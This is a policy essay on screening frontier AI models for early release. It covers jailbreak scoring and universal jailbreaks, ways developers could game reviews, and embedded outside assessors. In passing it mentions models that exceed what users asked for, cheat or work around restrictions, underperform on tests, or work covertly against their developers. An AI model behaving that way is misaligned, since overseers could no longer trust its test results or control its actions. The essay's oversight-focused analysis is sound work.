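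Amazon's finding might also rate CJS-0. Anthropic reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position. But Anthropic had a lot at stake when it ran those tests and drafted the scale, so a government that adopts the scale should do its own scoring.

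For clearance, a reviewer should also score every unfixed jailbreak as if it were already public. The scale gives a jailbreak the lowest discoverability score if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher is keeping it secret. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix it, but a cleared model may stay on sale for a year, long enough for someone else to find the technique or for it to leak. The scale covers only hacking, so biological risks would need their own version.

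### Why 99 percent against one attack isn't enough

The severity scale rates known jailbreaks, and Anthropic's 99 percent figure applies to one known technique. Because the company trained the classifier specifically to block that technique, a high score shows that the repair worked but provides little evidence of how the classifier would handle a technique nobody has tried.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark. The jailbroken model solved 83 percent of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10 percent with the safeguards on, and none after further repairs. That last result covered only OpenAI's own best attack, and the British institute still expected to find others.

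An attacker might eventually get through even with the known technique. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent tries. If monitoring closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent, though a determined attacker can open more accounts. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help the attacker.

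Developers argue that safeguards don't have to catch everything, because a serious attack takes many steps. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6 percent of the hacking cases in a deliberately difficult test. If an attack needs five requests and the system independently misses each one 19.4 percent of the time, all five get through about once in 3,600 tries (0.194^5 ≈ 0.0003).

A universal jailbreak undermines this argument because a technique that gets one request through will probably work on the next. If it works on 95 percent of requests, all five get through 77 percent of the time. The strength of the whole system therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, which is why OpenAI concentrates its testing there.

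A reviewer can measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass by recording how long skilled testers take to find a way past them. The testers should not have helped repair the safeguards, and they should get the same inside information and number of hours for every model. A model that withstands 500 hours of attack is better guarded than one that fails in five, though another team might get a different result.

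This sort of test takes too long for a quick screen. The work on Fable 5 before its launch took thousands of hours, and even 2,000 hours is 50 staff-weeks, compared with the 20 assumed earlier for a full review. In two staff-weeks, government testers could do little more than repeat known attacks, which is the least informative part of the testing. Safeguards can therefore rarely justify early clearance of a dangerous model for general release. The main exception would be a model that independent testers had attacked at length before the hold began, with their full results available to the government on the first day.

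### Limited access instead of a longer hold

A reviewer who isn't ready to clear a model for everyone can clear it for a small group, such as vetted security teams. These teams are much less likely than anonymous users to attack anyone, so wrongly clearing the model does less damage and the reviewer can accept a higher chance of doing so. Testing can continue in the meantime, and defenders can start fixing their software before attackers get the model.

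A preview also shows how safeguards affect users' work, which a hold cannot. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company wanted to learn whether legitimate users could still work efficiently when the safeguards sometimes blocked or delayed their requests. This also matters for safety, because a developer whose filters annoy customers will be under pressure to loosen them.

OpenAI objected that government-managed access keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and many of the defenders who need them. Approving customers one by one also gives officials power over which companies get an advantage, and takes up staff time without shortening the tests. A limited release still withholds the model from everyone who isn't approved, so it should have an end date and published rules for who can join.

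Vetting users does not prevent harm that a model causes on its own. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what its user wanted during programming tasks, including by taking unrequested actions, though this remained rare. Such behavior could harm a trusted hospital as easily as any other customer, so the reviewer needs separate behavioral tests even for a small release.

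Some limits on access can stay after general release. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive hacking and biology help for users who pass identity or institutional checks. In August it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to refuse fewer requests from security professionals. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of a set of advanced hacking requests, while Sol completed 2 percent under one of OpenAI's existing access programs. A clearance for Sol should not extend to this version. The reviewer should state which model, safeguards and group of users each clearance covers.

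### Safeguards that change after clearance

A developer can alter a hosted model's safeguards in an afternoon without changing the model. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It called this a safety margin, because a jailbreak that got slightly past the filters would usually reach only low-risk material. On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had narrowed the biology filters, which cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). By September 1, some users could also expect roughly 60 percent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

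If the filters had mostly been stopping students and doctors, Anthropic could remove many of those interruptions without letting more dangerous requests through. But after such a change, a reviewer who had cleared Fable 5 partly because of its wide safety margin would no longer know whether the original test results applied. Commercial pressure also favors looser filters. The founder of one company that routes requests to AI models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

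Anthropic promised in June to let the government test safeguards before it broadly releases a major new model, and to share any safeguards it builds in response to a serious jailbreak. Neither promise clearly covers a decision to relax the filters on a model already on sale. A clearance that relies on safeguards should require the developer to give notice and rerun the original tests before making any such change. The developer should report the share of dangerous requests that get through as well as the fall in false alarms, because a filter that blocked nothing would have no false alarms.

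## How developers could game each criterion, and what deters it

A developer games the review when it arranges a submission to satisfy a criterion without making the release as safe as the criterion assumes. For example, it might show reviewers strict filters that it plans to loosen after launch. A developer that loosens its filters after clearance only because customers complained is not gaming the review. Gaming can be lucrative, since leaving a 30-day hold on day 10 is worth $50 million if the new model would bring in $2.5 million a day.

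Proven cases of gaming are rare because outsiders seldom know what a company intended. Campos complained that Google released Gemini 2.5 long before publishing its system card, the safety report that normally accompanies a model, but could not tell whether Google had skipped the tests or was still checking the results.

### Training just under a compute line

The easiest way to pass a compute screen is to stop training just below the threshold. Heim and Koessler argued that a developer who cuts compute ends up with a worse model. This deters large cuts, but a small cut makes very little difference to the model. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a developer had planned a run of 1.05 × 10^26. Stopping at 0.99 × 10^26 avoids the review and uses about 6 percent less compute. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, that reduction equals about two weeks of growth. A developer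 that had planned 3 × 10^26 would fall more than eight months behind by stopping at the same point, and would probably accept the review instead.

A reviewer can look for gaming of a compute threshold by comparing reported training compute across the industry. If six models fall between 9 and 10 × 10^25 FLOP and none between 10 and 11 × 10^25, some of the developers were probably trying to stay just under a threshold of 10^26.

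Developers can also move work into stages that the form doesn't cover. If the form covers only pre-training, a company can shorten that stage and use the saved compute for reinforcement learning. It could also pay a contractor to generate synthetic data, so that the compute appears on the contractor's bill, or distill the model from a larger one that it never releases. Developers should therefore have to report all the compute used to produce the model, whoever paid for it, and name any larger model used to train it.

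All of these moves have ordinary commercial explanations, and there seems to be no documented case of a developer shrinking a frontier training run to stay under a threshold. In August 2025, Campos predicted that Meta, which had refused to sign the European code, would look for convenient readings of the law. He mentioned a notice on Meta's download page telling people not to deploy a model in the EU, which he thought regulators would reject. His prediction is informed speculation about Meta's motives and isn't evidence of gaming.

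### Small steps, selected scores and the word "frontier"

If a reviewer compares each model with its predecessor, a developer can split one advance into several releases. Suppose the rule allows a 3 percent gain each time and the developer has finished a model that is 9 percent better. It can save two weaker versions from the same training run, release them a month apart, and then release the finished model, all without a full review. Measuring every release against the last fully reviewed model removes the benefit of splitting. The reviewer can also ask about the most capable version the developer has already trained. A much stronger unreleased model suggests that the small step is part of a larger one.

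Selecting favorable scores is better documented. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

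The same companies also collected far more of the site's data, which they could use for training. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 percent. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a training mix from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

The private testing biased the published scores upward. But the site's operators allowed it, and the companies were competing for publicity, not trying to avoid a safety review. Most of the study's authors worked for Cohere, a rival developer with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

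A company seeking early clearance could use the same method to get a low score on a dangerous-capability test, by testing many versions and reporting only the lowest result. Suppose it tests 27 equally capable versions on 200 questions, and each has a true score of 50 percent. By chance alone, the lowest result will be about 7 points too low on average. With three versions, the average error is only about 3 points. Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard publish every score and limit how many private versions each company can test, for example to three at a time. A reviewing office could likewise require developers to register each test before running it and report all the results.

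A developer can avoid comparison altogether by declaring that its model isn't a frontier model. OpenAI did this when it launched GPT-4.1 without a system card on April 14, 2025. A company spokesperson said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Yet it scored higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks (Willison, *GPT-4.1*, 2025). OpenAI had planned to offer it only to software developers, but VentureBeat reports that the company added it to ChatGPT after users requested it.

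OpenAI kept to its position when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. According to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, a summary of a later TechCrunch article, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model raised substantial safety questions, but different ones from those a frontier model raises. The company also launched a web page for publishing safety results more often.

It is unclear whether this was gaming. OpenAI had no legal duty to publish a system card at the time, "frontier" had no agreed definition, and a model can be better at coding without being more dangerous overall. But OpenAI, which would have had to write the system card, also decided whether the model needed one. For early clearance, the reviewer should make that decision, using a test the developer can't redefine, and should make it again if the release reaches a much larger group of users.

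### Weak tests and selective reports

A developer can get a low score on a dangerous-capability test by giving the model poor tools, a small budget or few attempts. Any of these can look like an ordinary technical choice. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI recommends that reports describe the test set-up. A reviewer should ask for enough detail to rerun the test. Some models may also underperform in tests without their developers intending it, so a misleading score doesn't prove that the developer cheated.

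Selective reporting is harder to see from outside, because readers don't know what a company left out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has found problems by reading unpublished material. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to support much of a conclusion. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The miscounted answer looks like a mistake, but a company could do the same thing to mislead readers.

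A summary can also be accurate and still leave out how close a result is to a limit. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of the report Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. It also described the estimate as more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. If a developer gives only a verdict such as "below the threshold", the reviewer should ask for the estimate and its range.

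The main 2026 dispute under California's SB 53 was over what a company's own rule meant. The law took effect in January and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and not mislead the public about doing so. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of leaving out safeguards that its framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

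OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the violation remains an allegation.

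OpenAI's conduct isn't a clear case of gaming. According to Fortune (2026), the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but treated it as High anyway, as a precaution. It read the safeguards rule much less cautiously. A reviewer can avoid disputes over what a rule requires by asking the developer to explain, before testing starts, exactly which results would trigger each requirement. The developer would then have to settle any ambiguity before it knew which reading was more convenient.

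### Choosing a convenient baseline

A developer who argues that a release adds little risk can compare it with whichever existing model makes it look least alarming. It can also put far more effort into drawing out the best performance from a rival's open-weight model than from its own, which shrinks the measured gap between them. OpenAI did the opposite when it gave extra training only to its own model, gpt-oss.

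A developer could even create the baseline itself. Because the American framework reportedly covers only closed models, it could release an open-weight model without review and later cite that model as proof that a closed model of similar ability adds almost nothing to the baseline. To prevent this, the reviewer should exclude releases by the developer, its partners and its subsidiaries from the baseline unless those releases have had a full review.

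The reviewing office can remove most of a developer's remaining choice over baselines by keeping its own list, with one model for each dangerous skill, and testing those models itself with the same tools and budgets it uses for new ones. A developer could still argue that the list is out of date, but would have to do so openly.

### Reviewing one version and releasing another

All the criteria fail if the public gets a different model from the one reviewed. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard matched the one available to customers. A mismatch is not necessarily dishonest, since a developer may have good reasons to change a model during the hold, such as fixing a flaw that the testers found.

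For an open-weight model, the reviewer can easily check whether the public download is the same model that was tested. During testing, the reviewer records a hash of the parameter file, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one parameter. The reviewer then compares it with the hash of the public download.

Hosted models are harder to check because customers never see the file. The developer may also compress the parameters to save money, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The reviewer can instead keep a set of test questions, put them to the public service on launch day and see whether the scores and refusals match those of the version that passed. It should use ordinary paid accounts, since a dishonest developer could recognize an official account and route it to that version. It should also repeat the check at random times,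 because the developer can replace the model at any point.

### Making one trick insufficient

Using several different kinds of measures makes gaming harder because a trick that defeats one may not work on the others. Trimming the training run lowers the compute figure but doesn't change how well the model breaks into a network. If a developer had a 30 percent chance of fooling each of three independent checks, it would fool all three less than 3 percent of the time. The checks must be independent, though, and three tests of the same substituted model are not, because the substitution defeats all three.

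Tests that the developer has never seen protect against training to the test. A company could teach its model to fail the published hacking tasks while leaving the underlying skill intact. If the model fails 95 percent of the known tasks but only 60 percent of new ones of the same kind and difficulty, the reviewer should treat the known results as unreliable. However, outsiders can't easily spot mistakes in unseen tests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators that hide some or all of their methods. A government tester doesn't sell a competing model, but it can still write flawed questions. Developers therefore need a way to challenge results, for example by appealing to an independent expert who can see the questions.

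Employees know things that no test can reveal, such as how many versions the company tried before it submitted one. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Even if each of 20 people who know about a substituted model has only an independent 3 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 46 percent. A company can reduce that chance by telling fewer people, but then a smaller team has to run the scheme.

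### Duties tied to a goal

Campos argues that the European code is harder to game because it begins with a broad commitment to keep risks at an acceptable level, and its specific measures all serve that commitment. A developer that satisfies a measure in a way that defeats its purpose has still broken the commitment. If the only rule were a compute threshold, a company that trained to 99 percent of the limit would have no obligations, but the broader commitment still requires it to deal with any danger it knows about.

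The loophole is real, but the broad duty depends more on enforcement than the argument implies. The company will be the first to interpret "acceptable." The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a much narrower rule, and it still led to two opposite readings and no public ruling. An official with 30 days can check a number far more quickly than a claim that all risks are acceptable.

A standard is a weak constraint if the developer can rewrite it just before it applies. In an example from Campos, Anthropic removed some insider threats from its security standard for powerful models 10 days before releasing Claude Opus 4, which had to meet that standard. The company said it had changed its mind about the risk. Campos suspected that it was also not ready to defend against its own employees, though he preferred an open change to a broken promise.

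For early clearance, a broad duty works best as a duty to disclose. The developer would have to meet the numerical limits and declare that it knows of nothing that makes them misleading. A company that had split an advance into three releases could meet the capability limit and still be guilty of a false declaration. A duty to disclose is easier to enforce than a general duty to be safe, because emails and test logs can show what the company knew.

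### Random full reviews and the size of the penalty

The declaration deters a developer only if someone might check it. The reviewing office can fully review a random sample of the models it would otherwise clear early. It should draw the sample after developers have submitted their evidence, so that they can't submit honest evidence for the sampled models and doctored evidence for the rest. A hosted model can go on sale during the review, but an open-weight model should wait until the review is finished.

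Let *r* be the chance that a cleared model gets a full review, *d* the chance that the review detects gaming, *P* the penalty and *G* the gain from gaming. The developer receives *G* and can expect to pay *rdP* on average. Gaming doesn't pay if

*rdP* > *G*, or *P* > *G* / (*rd*).

If 10 percent of cases are reviewed, a review has a 50 percent chance of detecting gaming, and the developer gains $50 million from it, the penalty must exceed $50 million / (0.10 × 0.50) = $1 billion to deter gaming. The table shows how the required penalty falls as reviews become more frequent or more likely to detect gaming.

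| Review rate | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 50% | $1 billion |
| 10% | 80% | $625 million |
| 25% | 50% | $400 million |
| 25% | 80% | $250 million |

Most existing penalties are far smaller. Nolan puts the possible fines under SB 53 in the millions of dollars. At the minimum rate of $100,000 a day, the fines in Senator Warner's bill would take 27 years to reach $1 billion. Campos thought the EU might eventually fine a company 3 or 4 percent of its global revenue for resisting EU rules. At 3 percent, only a company with more than $33 billion in revenue would pay $1 billion. Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty.

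An office without the power to impose fines could still bar a developer from early clearance. For a company that releases six leading models a year and gains $50 million from each early clearance, a one-year ban would cost $300 million, and a ban of about three years and four months would cost $1 billion. The threat deters only companies that expect to qualify honestly in future. A developer whose models are all too dangerous to qualify would lose nothing from a ban, and if the scheme is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the terms can leave.

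Raising the chance of detection is often more practical than raising the penalty. Whistleblowers are especially useful because they can expose gaming in any release, not just those in the sample. If there is an independent 20 percent chance that an employee reports the scheme, the total chance of getting caught rises from 5 percent to 24 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.80), and the penalty needed to deter it falls from $1 billion to about $210 million.

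Sampling also takes relatively little staff time. If the screen clears 36 models a year, a 10 percent sample means three or four extra full reviews. At 10 to 20 staff-weeks each, these would add 36 to 72 staff-weeks a year to the 600 in the earlier example. They would provide some of the missing evidence on false clearances, but with so few reviews a year, the office would need a long time to estimate a low error rate.

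The office can estimate *d* by having colleagues prepare some doctored submissions and counting how many the reviewers catch. It must also separate dishonesty from error, because a $1 billion penalty for an honest mistake would scare careful companies away from early clearance. If the sample shows a higher score than the developer reported, the model should go into full review, and the large penalty should apply only if the developer knowingly misled the office.

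### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers who see only the finished model can miss much of what a developer did beforehand. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that such tests come too late to catch dangers that arise while a developer is still building a model or using it internally. Embedded assessors, who work inside the company, can also see evidence of gaming, such as unreported test runs or a stronger version the developer held back.

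On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

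The team's first report shows the value and limits of this access, though it concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not the safety of a particular release. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing.

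OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organizations. The terms are narrower.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December |
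| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training by studying models' internal workings | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

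Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls a similar right to explain its limits publicly essential to the agreement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the agreement's terms, under which OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. That is a serious restriction for detecting gaming, since the first sign of it may be a conversation with a worried engineer.

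Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the program falls short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements as standards develop.

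Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies' staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. The last objection matters most for early clearance, because even honest and competent assessors may hesitate to report a developer to the government if that developer can dismiss them.

The tasks announced for the assessors at OpenAI don't include checking a submission to a government reviewer, but the assessors are well placed to confirm the training compute, count the versions the company tested and compare the submitted model with the released one. For these checks to support early clearance, the government would have to set the questions and receive the unredacted answers, and the developer would have to give up the power to end the assessor's access during a review. *Trust but Verify* (2026),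 a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes a similar division of labor, in which companies disclose their evidence and government bodies have the power to verify it.

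## Combining the criteria, deciding, and reopening a clearance

Even with honest evidence, a reviewer has to combine findings that may conflict into one decision. A small model distilled from a flagship may score far below it on every test of dangerous capabilities, but its developer can't cite low training compute. A minor update to a strong flagship may be no more capable than the version testers have already cleared, but still score too high for its developer to argue that it couldn't cause serious harm.

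Requiring a model to pass every criterion would keep both of these models in full review, though neither adds much danger. Accepting any one criterion would let each developer pick whichever suited it. A developer that had trained a powerful model with little compute would cite the compute, and one that had used a lot would cite a rival's model. Under a points system, a model's poor biology scores could offset its ability to break into hospital networks.

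### How many mistakes each rule allows

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose developers submit 60 releases a year, of which 6 are dangerous enough that a full review would stop or restrict them. Suppose also that each screen passes 10 percent of the dangerous models and 80 percent of the 54 safe ones.

A single screen clears 6 × 0.10 = 0.6 dangerous models a year, or about one every 20 months. If a model must pass two independent screens, this falls to 6 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.06 a year, or about one every 17 years. But safe models must also pass both screens, so only about 35 of the 54 leave review early (54 × 0.80 × 0.80), compared with 43 under a single screen.

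| Rule | False clearances a year | Safe models cleared early | Needless holds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass one screen | 0.6 | 43 | 11 |
| Pass both of two independent screens | 0.06 | 35 | 19 |
| Pass either of two independent screens | 1.1 | 52 | 2 |
| Pass two screens that use the same flawed data | about 0.6 | about 43 | about 11 |

A second screen adds nothing if it repeats the first one's mistake. If a developer tested its model with poor tools, and the reviewer uses those scores both to compare the model with a reference and to check that it is below the danger threshold, a dangerous model that passes one check will almost certainly pass the other. Even a modest overlap makes the second screen less effective. If a fifth of the dangerous models that pass the first screen also pass the second for the same reason, and the second catches 90 percent of the rest, about 0.17 dangerous models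 get through each year, nearly three times as many as with independent screens.

The best rule depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If a false clearance does 99 times as much damage as a needless hold, the mistakes from a single screen do as much damage in a year as 70 needless holds (0.6 × 99 + 11). That is worse than having no early clearance and holding all 54 safe models. Requiring a model to pass both screens cuts the damage to the equivalent of 25 needless holds, while clearing a model that passes either one raises it to 115.

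If a false clearance is only 9 times as damaging, accepting either screen is best, at 12, compared with 16 for one screen and 20 for both. The break-even ratio is 16. A government worried about biological weapons or attacks on hospitals will probably set the ratio well above that, and should require both screens. A third screen would hold about 7 more safe models a year and prevent only 0.054 false clearances, so it isn't worth adding even at a ratio of 99.

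The reviewer can do better by giving each model two ways to qualify. A model could score well below the danger threshold, or it could be no more dangerous than a model the government has fully reviewed and cleared for the same kind of release. Either way, the developer's evidence and the government's own tests would both have to show that the model qualifies. If all four checks were independent and had the error rates above, about 0.12 dangerous models would get through each year, and 47 of the 54 safe ones would leave review early. The total damage would equal that of about 19 needless holds. Real checks are not fully independent, so the result would be worse, but the distilled model and the minor update could both leave early.

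The other criteria have supporting roles. A compute floor exempts small models before any testing. Marginal risk affects how sure the reviewer has to be. Safeguards mainly determine who can use the model.

### What the developer files

The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a good template for the developer's file, and several leading companies already have to prepare the report it describes. The report covers the model, the versions the developer will release, and the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, including the safety margins. It also contains all relevant test results, a description of how the developer ran each test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test.

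Reading samples can reveal that a model scored badly because its tools were broken. But if this happened in 10 percent of runs, a reviewer who read five random samples would miss it 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). With 30 samples, the chance of missing it falls to about 4 percent. Under the code, the AI Office can ask for more samples later, but a reviewer with only a few days should get them at the start.

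The code also requires the developer to list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. This is useful for early clearance because the reviewer can turn the list into grounds for reopening the decision. A request for early clearance should add:

- the total training compute and the name of any larger model used in training
- the proposed reference model for each dangerous skill, with scores for both models
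- every test run, including abandoned ones, and the most capable version trained so far
- the planned users, tools and safeguards
- a signed declaration that the developer knows of nothing that makes the file misleading.

Under the code, a developer acting in good faith can sometimes send its full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies a shorter one in the meantime. Early clearance can't work this way, because the model would be on sale before the reviewer saw the evidence.

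### The order of checks

The reviewer should start with the checks that take the least work:

1. Confirm that the file is complete and record which version of the model it describes.
2. Apply the compute floor. Small models leave at this point, unless they are specialized biological models or derive from a larger one.
3. Read the file for any finding that rules out early clearance.
4. Run the government's own tests, with new tasks and with the reference model alongside.
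5. Decide whether the model qualifies through its low scores or through comparison with the reference.
6. Estimate the marginal risk and decide how much doubt is tolerable.
7. Decide which users the clearance covers and write down the reasons.

Suppose reading the file takes one staff-day and testing takes nine. If reviewers can decide a third of requests from the file alone, the average request takes seven staff-days instead of ten.

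Some findings should veto early clearance, however good the other results are:

- Government testers get the model to do a dangerous task that the developer reported it had failed.
- The developer can't rule out that the model has reached a danger threshold that its reference model had not.
- The model has gained more than the permitted amount in any one dangerous skill.
- The model cheats or works around restrictions much more often than its reference.
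- The file omits test runs or describes a different version from the one planned for release.

The list of vetoes should stay short. If each of the five independently held 3 percent of safe models in review by mistake, together they would hold about 14 percent, or nearly 8 of the 54.

### Missing evidence

A developer may lack evidence through no fault of its own. The European code normally requires outside evaluators, but a developer can go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

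A reviewer can do the same by widening the safety margin. In the earlier hacking example, where 50 percent on a 200-task test was the danger threshold, the limit for early clearance was about 25 percent. If the reviewer added another 10 points to the margin because no outsider had tested the model, the limit would fall to about 15 percent.

A wider margin can't make up for a missing test of a dangerous skill, because the reviewer has no score to add it to. In that case the model should stay in full review, where testers can run the missing test. The 30 days should keep running, so that a developer with an incomplete file loses its chance of early clearance but doesn't face a longer hold. A new company with no reviewed reference model can still qualify through low scores.

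### Who decides

One named official should sign each early clearance. The heads of the hacking and biology teams should each be able to block it in their own field, but not grant it alone. The August framework reportedly spreads the review among several officials. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A civilian official could explain decisions more openly, but would still need the NSA's classified test results.

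In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes that every review end in one of five outcomes, each with written reasons: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. An early decision needs only three possible outcomes: clear the model, clear it for a limited group, or keep it in review. The office should make clear that keeping a model in review does not mean it has found the model dangerous, since customers and investors may otherwise assume so.

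De Mooy also wants to let a developer release a model when the time limit expires, unless the government invokes a legal power to hold it. That default suits a voluntary scheme, but early clearance needs the opposite one. If the office hasn't reached a decision by the end of the quick screen, the model should stay in review until the hold ends. Otherwise, an overworked office would clear models early just because it had fallen behind.

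A developer that disagrees has little recourse under the White House order, which states that it creates no right enforceable in court. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to provide for judicial review of restrictions on models. But a lawsuit would usually outlast a 30-day hold, so developers refused early clearance need a faster way to appeal. An official who took no part in the decision could review the file within three working days.

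### Three invented releases

The following models are fictional. They all take the same 200-task hacking test, with a danger threshold of 50 percent and an early-clearance limit of 25 percent.

**Heron Mini** is a smaller version of Heron, which passed a full review two months ago for general release on its developer's servers. The developer trained Mini with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, below a floor of 5 × 10^24, but the floor doesn't exempt Mini because the developer distilled it from Heron. Government testers give both models 200 new tasks. Heron solves 40 percent and Mini 22 percent, close to the developer's figures. Allowing for sampling error, the gap is between 9 and 27 percentage points. Mini also does worse on every biology test, cheats about as often as Heron and has the same filters.

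The reviewer clears Heron Mini on day 8 because it qualifies both by its low score and by comparison with Heron. The clearance covers use on the developer's servers with Heron's filters, and doesn't allow the developer to publish the weights. The office could still pick Mini at random for a full review.

**Kestrel 3** is an upgrade to Kestrel 2, which also passed a full review. Kestrel 3's general capability score has barely changed, but its hacking score has risen from 24 to 41 percent. The true gain is probably between 8 and 26 points, so chance can't explain it. Adding 10 points for better elicitation and 10 for future tools would put Kestrel 3 above the danger threshold.

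Kestrel 3's developer replies that its filters block a known attack 99 percent of the time, and that a rival already sells an equally capable model. But the reviewer can't establish in a few days how the filters would handle new attacks, and the rival's model has its own filters, so criminals may get little help from it. The reviewer keeps Kestrel 3 in full review because of the jump in hacking ability, though vetted security teams could use it in the meantime. The testers should first check whether the model cheated on the test. If it did, the jump might disappear and the hold could end early.

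**Plover** is an open-weight model slightly behind the best one available. The American framework reportedly leaves such models out, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the text disclaims any restriction on open models after release. So the example assumes a government that reviews open models too.

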